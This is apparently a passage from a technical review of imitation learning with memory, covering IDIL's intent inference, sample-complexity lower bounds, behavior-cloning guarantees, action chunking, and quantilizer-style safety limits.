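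The goal is to match the enlarged occupancy measure $\rho(s,a,x,x^-)$. Seo and Unhelkar prove that two models agree on it if and only if they agree on two smaller measures, $\rho(s,a,x)$ and $\rho(s,x,x^-)$. The reason is that each smaller measure determines one part of the model:

$$\pi(a \mid s,x) = \frac{\rho(s,a,x)}{\sum_{a'}\rho(s,a',x)}, \qquad \zeta(x \mid s,x^-) = \frac{\rho(s,x,x^-)}{\sum_{x'}\rho(s,x',x^-)}$$

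These ratios define a Markov projection, with the intent as part of the state in the first and as the action in the second.

Each round of training has three steps:

1. Find the most probable sequence of intents for each demonstration under the current model. The *Viterbi algorithm* does this by storing, for every step and every intent, the best sequence that ends there. A demonstration of $h$ steps with $|X|$ intents takes about $h|X|^2$ operations.
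2. Treat $(s,x)$ as the state and update the policy to match $\rho(s,a,x)$.
3. Treat $(s,x^-)$ as the state and the intent as the action, and update the intent dynamics to match $\rho(s,x,x^-)$.

Both updates use IQ-Learn, an imitation method that learns a value function instead of training a discriminator.

Suppose IDIL starts on the ten forks with two intents that are equally likely at each fork. Under the first intent, the model turns left with probability 0.51, and under the second, with probability 0.49. The Viterbi algorithm labels every left turn with the first intent and every right turn with the second. In the driver's trips, the labels never change, so the model learns that intents persist and copies her. In the trips of someone who tosses a coin at each fork, the labels change half the time, so the model learns to turn at random. Because IDIL uses the order of the steps in each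 demonstration, it can tell these two people apart, which the methods with one code per episode cannot do.

This can fail from a different starting point. Suppose the model initially picks the first intent with probability 0.9 at every fork, and turns left half of the time on the first intent and 40% of the time on the second. For a right turn, the first intent has a probability of $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$ and the second $0.1 \times 0.6 = 0.06$, and for a left turn the gap is wider. So every step in every trip is labeled with the first intent. The updates then produce a model that always picks the first intent and turns left half of the time, just like the coin-tossing learner, and further rounds don't change it. Chen and colleagues warn about this kind of collapse into a single policy.

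### What the convergence theorem covers

Seo and Unhelkar prove that the mismatch in the enlarged counts never increases from one round to the next if the updates are small enough and three different estimates of the person's enlarged counts approximately agree. They acknowledge that this guarantees only a local optimum of an approximate objective.

The approximation matters a great deal here. The person's true enlarged counts are unknown, so the theorem replaces them with

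$$\rho_E(s,a)\; p(x,x^- \mid s,a,\mathcal{N})$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ is the current model. This formula fills in the intents with the model's own beliefs. The model's enlarged counts split in the same way, into $\rho_{\mathcal{N}}(s,a)$ times the same conditional probability. The second factor cancels, and the mismatch after each inference step equals the ordinary mismatch in state-action counts, as the proof itself shows. It is zero for the coin-tossing learner, so the theorem gives no reason for training to leave that solution. The algorithm can do better than its theorem because it infers intents from whole trajectories, but the theorem doesn't show that it will.

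### Landmarks and boxes

Seo and Unhelkar's main test is their landmark task, where a hand-written expert repeatedly picks a landmark it hasn't visited and walks to it. In OneMover, a simulated expert carries boxes to a truck. In Movers, a person does this with a robot teammate, and the data are 66 human demonstrations, 44 of them for training. The table shows the average of the best scores from three training runs. The last column is for a version given the true intents for 20% of the demonstrations.

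| Task | Expert | IQ-Learn, no intents | Option-GAIL | IDIL | IDIL, some labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 landmarks | 15.2 | −2.6 | −10.5 | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| 3 landmarks | 22.3 | 6.1 | −11.3 | 20.6 | 22.3 |
| 4 landmarks | 29.1 | −8.7 | −13.3 | 13.6 | 24.6 |
| 5 landmarks | 40.1 | −10.9 | −12.9 | 27.9 | 32.8 |
| OneMover | −46.8 | −45.7 | −200 | −45.5 | −46.0 |
| Movers (people) | −67.6 | −65.6 | −200 | −68.3 | −68.2 |

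On the landmark tasks, intents made a large difference. A learner that receives only its position can't determine which landmark it was heading for, and IQ-Learn failed on all four versions. On the human demonstrations, however, IQ-Learn did as well as IDIL and the people. The reward measures how quickly the boxes reach the truck, not whether the learner picks them up in the order people do, so this result doesn't show that the people had no plans. But in the one task with human data, the reward gives no evidence that modeling plans helps.

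Option-GAIL's poor results seem to come from training difficulties rather than its objective. Seo and Unhelkar suspect that the way they encoded the box-moving tasks made the discriminator's input too large. They also found Option-GAIL's training less stable on the standard simulated control tasks.

The better evidence on human plans is how well the models recovered them. With labels for 20% of the demonstrations, IDIL identified the person's intent at 60% of the steps in Movers, against 38% for Option-GAIL and about 20% for guessing. It reached 93% with three landmarks and 83% with five. Seo and Unhelkar judged the variety of the learned behavior only by looking at trajectory plots.

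### Several plans can explain the same trips

A model can match whole trajectories perfectly without identifying the person's plan. Someone who turns at random at every fork might keep one intent and toss a coin each time, or might form a new intent at every fork and follow it strictly. Both explanations give the trips the same probabilities, so the difference doesn't matter for imitation on the same road. It does matter if engineers want to use the inferred intent to predict what a person will do somewhere else, or to change the learner's behavior by setting its intent.

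Sharma and colleagues studied an agent that draws a circle clockwise and then retraces it counterclockwise. The agent passes through every position in both directions, so the two directions need different codes (values of the hidden variable) at each position. But the same code doesn't have to mean "clockwise" all the way around. Their method first split the drawing into semicircles, which they call a valid solution. It separated clockwise from counterclockwise only after they added a penalty for each change of code, which favors plans that last. The penalty reflects the engineers' assumption that a person's plans last, which is often true.

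The number of plans is another such assumption. On the standard control tasks, Seo and Unhelkar set it to four, following Jing et al., although the demonstrators may have had no plans at all. *Open-World Skill Discovery from Unsegmented Demonstrations* (2025) instead looks for the boundaries between skills. A model predicts each action from past observations, and a high prediction error indicates that a new skill has begun. For the driver at the forks, a predictor that also remembers her turns has an error of 0.69 nats at the first fork and zero at the other nine, so it would find a boundary at the first fork, where her choice becomes visible.

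### What the plan leaves out

A per-step discriminator still can't detect any dependence on the past that $x$ doesn't carry. In the landmark task, for example, the expert never returns to a landmark, but IDIL's intent dynamics depend only on the position and the previous intent, which do not include the full list of visited landmarks.

With two landmarks, the previous intent is enough, and IDIL matched the expert. With three, suppose the expert has just reached B. If B was its first landmark, it goes to A or C with equal probability. If B was its second, it goes to the one it hasn't visited, which is equally often A and C. The expert therefore leaves B for each of them half of the time, and the matching model chooses between them with equal probability. As a result, the model's third choice is its first landmark half of the time, whereas the expert never goes back. Over these three choices,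 the model still matches the expert's enlarged counts exactly, so a discriminator that received the position, the action and both intents would output one half throughout. The model is the Markov projection of the expert onto the enlarged state.

Revisiting landmarks wastes time, which may explain part of IDIL's shortfall with more landmarks. Something else must also contribute, because with four landmarks the labels raised the score from 13.6 to 24.6 without changing what the intent could represent.

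Engineers could let $x$ record both the current target and the landmarks already visited. With five landmarks, $x$ would then have 80 possible values instead of five, and the inference step would take 256 times as many operations. Engineers could also give the learner a plan and let the discriminator read the full history. The discriminator would then need no labels for the person's plan, and the learner would use its own plan only as memory, whether or not it matched anything the person had in mind.

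## What does a guarantee about whole trajectories require?

A learner with memory can, in principle, reproduce a person's whole trajectories if its discriminator sees the full history and the learner has unlimited demonstrations. A finite set of recordings may not contain the information the learner needs, and then no training method can supply it.

### A rule that 99,999 demonstrations do not reveal

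Lazzati and Metelli prove this with a simple environment. An episode has $H$ steps and always starts in the same state. After each step, the environment moves to one of $S-1$ states uniformly at random, whatever the demonstrator does. (It has one more state, which it never enters in the case described here.) The demonstrator takes the same action at every step but the last. At the last step it chooses between two actions based on the entire sequence of states so far, and any rule from sequences to actions is allowed.

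With 11 states and six steps, there are $10^5$ equally likely sequences, so a rule is a list of 100,000 choices. Suppose the list is random and the learner receives 99,999 demonstrations. Each sequence is missing from the demonstrations with probability $(1 - 10^{-5})^{99{,}999}$, which is slightly more than $1/e$ (about 37%). The learner can only guess on a missing sequence, so it takes the wrong last action in about 18% of episodes.

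Lazzati and Metelli state the result in terms of the L1 distance, the sum over all trajectories of the absolute difference between the two probabilities, which is twice the total variation distance. After

$$N = (S-1)^{H-1} - 1$$

demonstrations, the expected L1 distance between the demonstrator and the learner is still at least $1/e$. One more step in the episode multiplies $N$ by ten in this example. The theorem's wording suggests that a single demonstrator defeats every algorithm. The proof shows something slightly weaker, that every algorithm has some demonstrator that defeats it, since a program that always output one particular rule would copy that rule perfectly.

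The proof allows any learner and gives it the exact environment dynamics, so practice in a simulator would not help. A discriminator does not help either, because everything it learns about the demonstrator comes from the same recordings. When the learner meets a sequence missing from those recordings, the best discriminator for them classifies the episode as the learner's whichever action the learner takes. The learner cannot avoid these sequences, because the environment determines them.

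The per-step counts are much easier to learn. Each of the ten possible last states ends 10,000 different sequences, so a rule chosen at random splits the last action almost evenly in each state. About 10,000 demonstrations are enough to estimate each split to within three percentage points. A learner that tosses a coin at the last step nearly matches these counts but takes the wrong last action in half of all episodes.

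Fewer demonstrations can also be enough when the target is weaker than the full trajectory distribution, such as the distribution of total reward. Lazzati and Metelli show that the exponential bound still applies to this target if closeness is measured in total variation. Their reward function gives each combination of state, action and step its own power of ten, so every trajectory has a different total. But the totals are all close to zero, so the Wasserstein distance hardly distinguishes them. In that distance, a number of demonstrations that grows like $SAH^3/\epsilon^2$, where $A$ is the number of actions, is enough to estimate the person's distribution of total reward to within $\epsilon$ for every reward function at once.

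### Cloning with a limited set of rules

The lower bound assumes the demonstrator can use any rule. If engineers can limit the possible rules in advance, they need far fewer demonstrations and may not need a discriminator.

Behavior cloning usually minimizes the *log loss*, the negative log-probability that the learner gives to the demonstrator's recorded actions. Suppose the learner predicts each action from the full history. The environment's responses cancel from the ratio of trajectory probabilities, as they did for the trajectory-level discriminator, so the expected log loss of a whole trajectory is

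$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\Big[\sum_t -\log \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\Big] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_E \,\|\, p_\pi) + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\Big[\sum_t -\log \pi_E(a_t \mid h_t)\Big]$$

The last term doesn't depend on the learner, so minimizing a sum of per-step losses minimizes the Kullback-Leibler divergence between whole trajectories. This is the *chain rule* for that divergence. In the three-step drive, a learner with memory can reduce the divergence to zero. A memoryless learner that uses the step number can reduce it only to 0.69, because it gives each of the driver's two trajectories half of its true probability.

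Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, turn this into a guarantee for finite data. They measure error by the squared *Hellinger distance*,

$$D_H^2(p,q) = \sum_\tau \big(\sqrt{p(\tau)} - \sqrt{q(\tau)}\big)^2$$

which lies between 0 and 2, and whose square root is at least the total variation distance. Let $\Pi$ be the finite set of policies that the learner can choose from, and suppose that it contains the demonstrator's policy. Then after $n$ demonstrations, with probability at least $1-\delta$, cloning with the log loss gives

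$$D_H^2(p_{\hat\pi}, p_E) \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The episode length does not appear in the bound. Foster and colleagues define policies as functions of the current state, but the state can be the whole history, as in their application of the result to language models.

The difficulty now comes entirely from $|\Pi|$. In the environment with 100,000 sequences, there are $2^{100{,}000}$ possible unrestricted rules for the last step, and the natural logarithm of that number is 69,315. To guarantee a squared distance of at most 0.1, the bound requires about 1.4 million demonstrations.

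If the last action depends only on the current state and the state at one particular earlier step, there are 100 combinations and $2^{100}$ possible rules, and with $\delta = 0.01$ the bound requires 1,478 demonstrations. If engineers don't know which of the four earlier random states matters, the set of rules is four times as large, which adds only 28 demonstrations. Limited memory therefore takes relatively few demonstrations to learn, even if nobody knows in advance which part of the past the person uses, as long as the set of possibilities is small.

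The experiments of Foster and colleagues fit this account. They trained neural networks to imitate others of the same design, so the set of policies contained the demonstrator. On a simulated walker and an Atari game, with between 50 and 500 steps per episode, the learner's shortfall in reward hardly depended on episode length. These tasks need the same rule at every step. On a third task, the learner had to close every open bracket in a sequence in the right order, which takes more memory as the sequence gets longer. There the shortfall grew with length, as did a rough measure of the demonstrator network's complexity.

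When the demonstrator is a person, nobody can check that $\Pi$ contains them. The guarantee can still hold when hidden causes, such as a destination, influence the person's actions, but only if the learner's network can represent the person's action probabilities averaged over those causes.

### When no available policy copies the person

A memoryless learner that imitates a person with memory violates the assumption that the learner's set of policies contains the demonstrator's. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) give this as an example of *misspecification* in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. They ask how much worse the learner does than the best policy in the set.

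The driver who holds her phone throughout 1% of trips, and never touches it on the others, shows what can happen. The log loss and the per-step discriminator both lead a memoryless learner to the policy that holds the phone with probability 0.01 at every step. But that is not the memoryless policy whose trajectories are closest to hers:

| Memoryless policy | $D_H^2$ from the driver, 10 steps | $D_H^2$ from the driver, 100 steps |
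|---|---|---|
| Holds the phone with probability 0.01 per step | 0.108 | 0.796 |
| Never holds the phone | 0.010 | 0.010 |

A policy of never holding the phone reproduces 99% of her trips exactly, whatever their length. But its log loss is infinite because it gives zero probability to something she sometimes does. The policy with the lowest log loss is about 11 times as far from her behavior as the best policy on ten-step trips, and about 79 times as far on 100-step trips.

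Rohatgi and colleagues prove that this growth reflects a general limit. If the best available policy has a squared Hellinger distance of $\varepsilon^2$ from the demonstrator, the log loss can select a policy whose squared distance is of order $\varepsilon^2 H$, capped at a constant. Their modified log loss keeps the factor close to $H$ in the worst case, and no objective that sums per-step losses can do fundamentally better. The limit also applies to methods that query the demonstrator during training.

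The *$\rho$-estimator*, a method from statistics, gets within a constant factor of the best policy whatever the length of the episode. Like adversarial imitation, it solves a min-max problem, and Rohatgi and colleagues consider it computationally impractical. They also show that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can get close to a constant factor for a simple family of sequence models. With two possible actions, an efficient algorithm can divide the factor $H$ by any fixed number, but the computation grows quickly with that number. So a trajectory-level objective can have a better optimum than any per-step loss, but finding that optimum may be infeasible.

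Foster and colleagues show that the log loss remains safe if the set contains a policy close to the demonstrator in $\chi^2$-divergence, which heavily penalizes a policy for giving very low probability to something the demonstrator does. The phone driver example fails this condition. With ten steps, the misspecification term in their bound is about 7.9 even for the best memoryless policy, but the distance being bounded cannot exceed 2, so the bound is uninformative.

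### Predicting several actions at once

Many robot policies now use *action chunking*, in which the policy outputs a sequence of actions from one observation and carries them out before choosing again. Lazzati and Metelli describe this as an implicit way of learning policies with memory. Each action can depend on earlier actions in the same chunk, but each new chunk depends only on the new observation.

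Suppose that, on the ten identical forks, a learner produces each chunk as often as the driver does, given the current observation. The driver keeps to one side for the whole trip.

| Actions per chunk | Possible chunks | Trips that keep to one side |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 4 | 6.25% |
| 5 | 32 | 50% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 100% |

All four learners turn left exactly half the time at every fork, as she does. They match her *marginal* distributions, the distribution of states and actions at each step taken separately. Only the last learner matches her *joint* distribution, the probabilities of whole trajectories. Marginal imitation is enough if we only care where a robot's hand is at the end of a task, but not if we care whether the hand went around an obstacle on the same side throughout.

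*Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning* (2023) theoretically analyzes learners that predict sequences of actions. The analysis allows the demonstrator to have memory and doesn't require engineers to question the demonstrator during training. The learner's error depends on how well it matches the distribution of the demonstrator's actions given the observation at each step. When the demonstrator is a person with memory, a learner can match that distribution perfectly and still get the joint distribution wrong, as the first three rows of the table show.

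The same paper assumes that each chunk comes with low-level controllers that push the robot back toward the intended path when it drifts. Without them, a chunk is a fixed list of commands, and small disturbances accumulate until the next observation. The need for correction limits how long a chunk can be, and therefore how much memory chunking can provide. A chunk that contains both a lane change and the mirror check before it would last about four seconds, during which the learner would not react to a braking car. Even with chunks that long, the learner cannot connect the check to the lane change if the check ends one chunk and the lane change starts the next.

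Chunks also become harder to learn as they get longer, because the number of possible chunks doubles with each two-way choice. The exponential growth remains, but it depends on the length of the chunk instead of the episode.

### Events that the person would never cause

Some proposals in AI safety try to limit a powerful system to what a person might plausibly do. One version, the *quantilizer*, takes a model of human behavior, ranks its possible trajectories by some goal, and picks at random from the best fraction $q$. Any event is then at most $1/q$ times as likely as in the model. If a disaster has a probability of one in a million when the person acts, and $q$ is 1%, its probability under the quantilizer is at most one in 10,000. This reasoning requires the model to be right about the probabilities of events, not just about averages.

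Suppose a quantilizer with $q = 25\%$ uses the memoryless learner from the three-step drive as its model, and its goal rewards lane changes and slightly penalizes time spent on mirror checks. The best quarter of the learner's drives are exactly its unchecked lane changes, so the quantilizer makes an unchecked lane change on every drive. If it used the driver herself as its model, it would never make one. Equal visit counts limit the chance of a bad event at a single step, but they don't limit the chance of a bad combination of ordinary steps.

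A guarantee on whole trajectories does bound such events. Foster and colleagues use an inequality in their proofs that, applied to any event $B$, gives

$$\Pr\nolimits_{\hat\pi}(B) \le 2\Pr\nolimits_{E}(B) + D_H^2(p_{\hat\pi}, p_E)$$

Here $B$ can be any set of trajectories, such as all drives with an unchecked lane change. If the person never produces a trajectory in $B$, the bound equals the squared Hellinger distance. A bound based on total variation distance would be much weaker, since a squared Hellinger distance of 0.001 allows a total variation distance of up to 0.032.

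The added term is too large to give a useful guarantee against very rare disasters. The learner above whose last action depends on the current state and one unknown earlier state needs about 1,500 demonstrations to bring the term down to 0.1, about 150,000 to reach 0.001, and about 150 million to reach one in a million. A fixed set of recordings cannot show that someone would never do something unless we assume that $\Pi$ contains only people who would not.

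*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) instead keeps the demonstrator available while the imitator acts. It also drops the assumption that episodes restart, so an early mistake can change everything that follows. The paper claims the first formal results for imitation without resets and the first finite error bounds for an agent in general environments, where earlier results covered only behavior in the limit. Its imitator deliberately underestimates the probability that the demonstrator would take each action, and lets the demonstrator decide with the probability left over. The aim is for any event that would be unlikely with the demonstrator in control the whole time to remain unlikely.

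A simplified calculation shows why underestimating helps. Let $q(a \mid h)$ be the probability that the imitator itself takes action $a$ after history $h$, and let $\theta(h) = 1 - \sum_a q(a \mid h)$ be the probability that it hands over. If $q(a \mid h)$ is never more than $\pi_E(a \mid h)$, then the total probability of each action is

$$q(a \mid h) + \theta(h)\,\pi_E(a \mid h) \le \big(1 + \theta(h)\big)\,\pi_E(a \mid h)$$

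Multiplying over all steps shows that no event can be more than $e^{\Theta}$ times as likely as it is under the demonstrator, where $\Theta$ is the largest total of the hand-over probabilities along any trajectory. If $\Theta$ is 3, an event with a probability of one in a million under the demonstrator has a probability of at most about 20 in a million. An event that the demonstrator never causes has probability zero, which a bound with an added term cannot guarantee.

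The calculation assumes that the imitator underestimates the probability of each action the demonstrator might take. The imitator can make this very likely by considering many candidate models of the demonstrator and giving each action the lowest probability that any plausible candidate gives it, but only if the real person is among the candidates. A set of candidates rich enough to describe people is too large to track in full, and the proof would not cover a neural network that approximates the process. The person must also be able to take over at any moment, which is realistic for a slow office task but much less so for a car at highway speed.

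The exponential lower bound also applies here. In the environment with 100,000 sequences, an imitator that allows for every possible rule cannot rule out either option for the last action after a sequence it has not seen, so it must hand over each time. This would happen about 63,000 times in its first 100,000 episodes.
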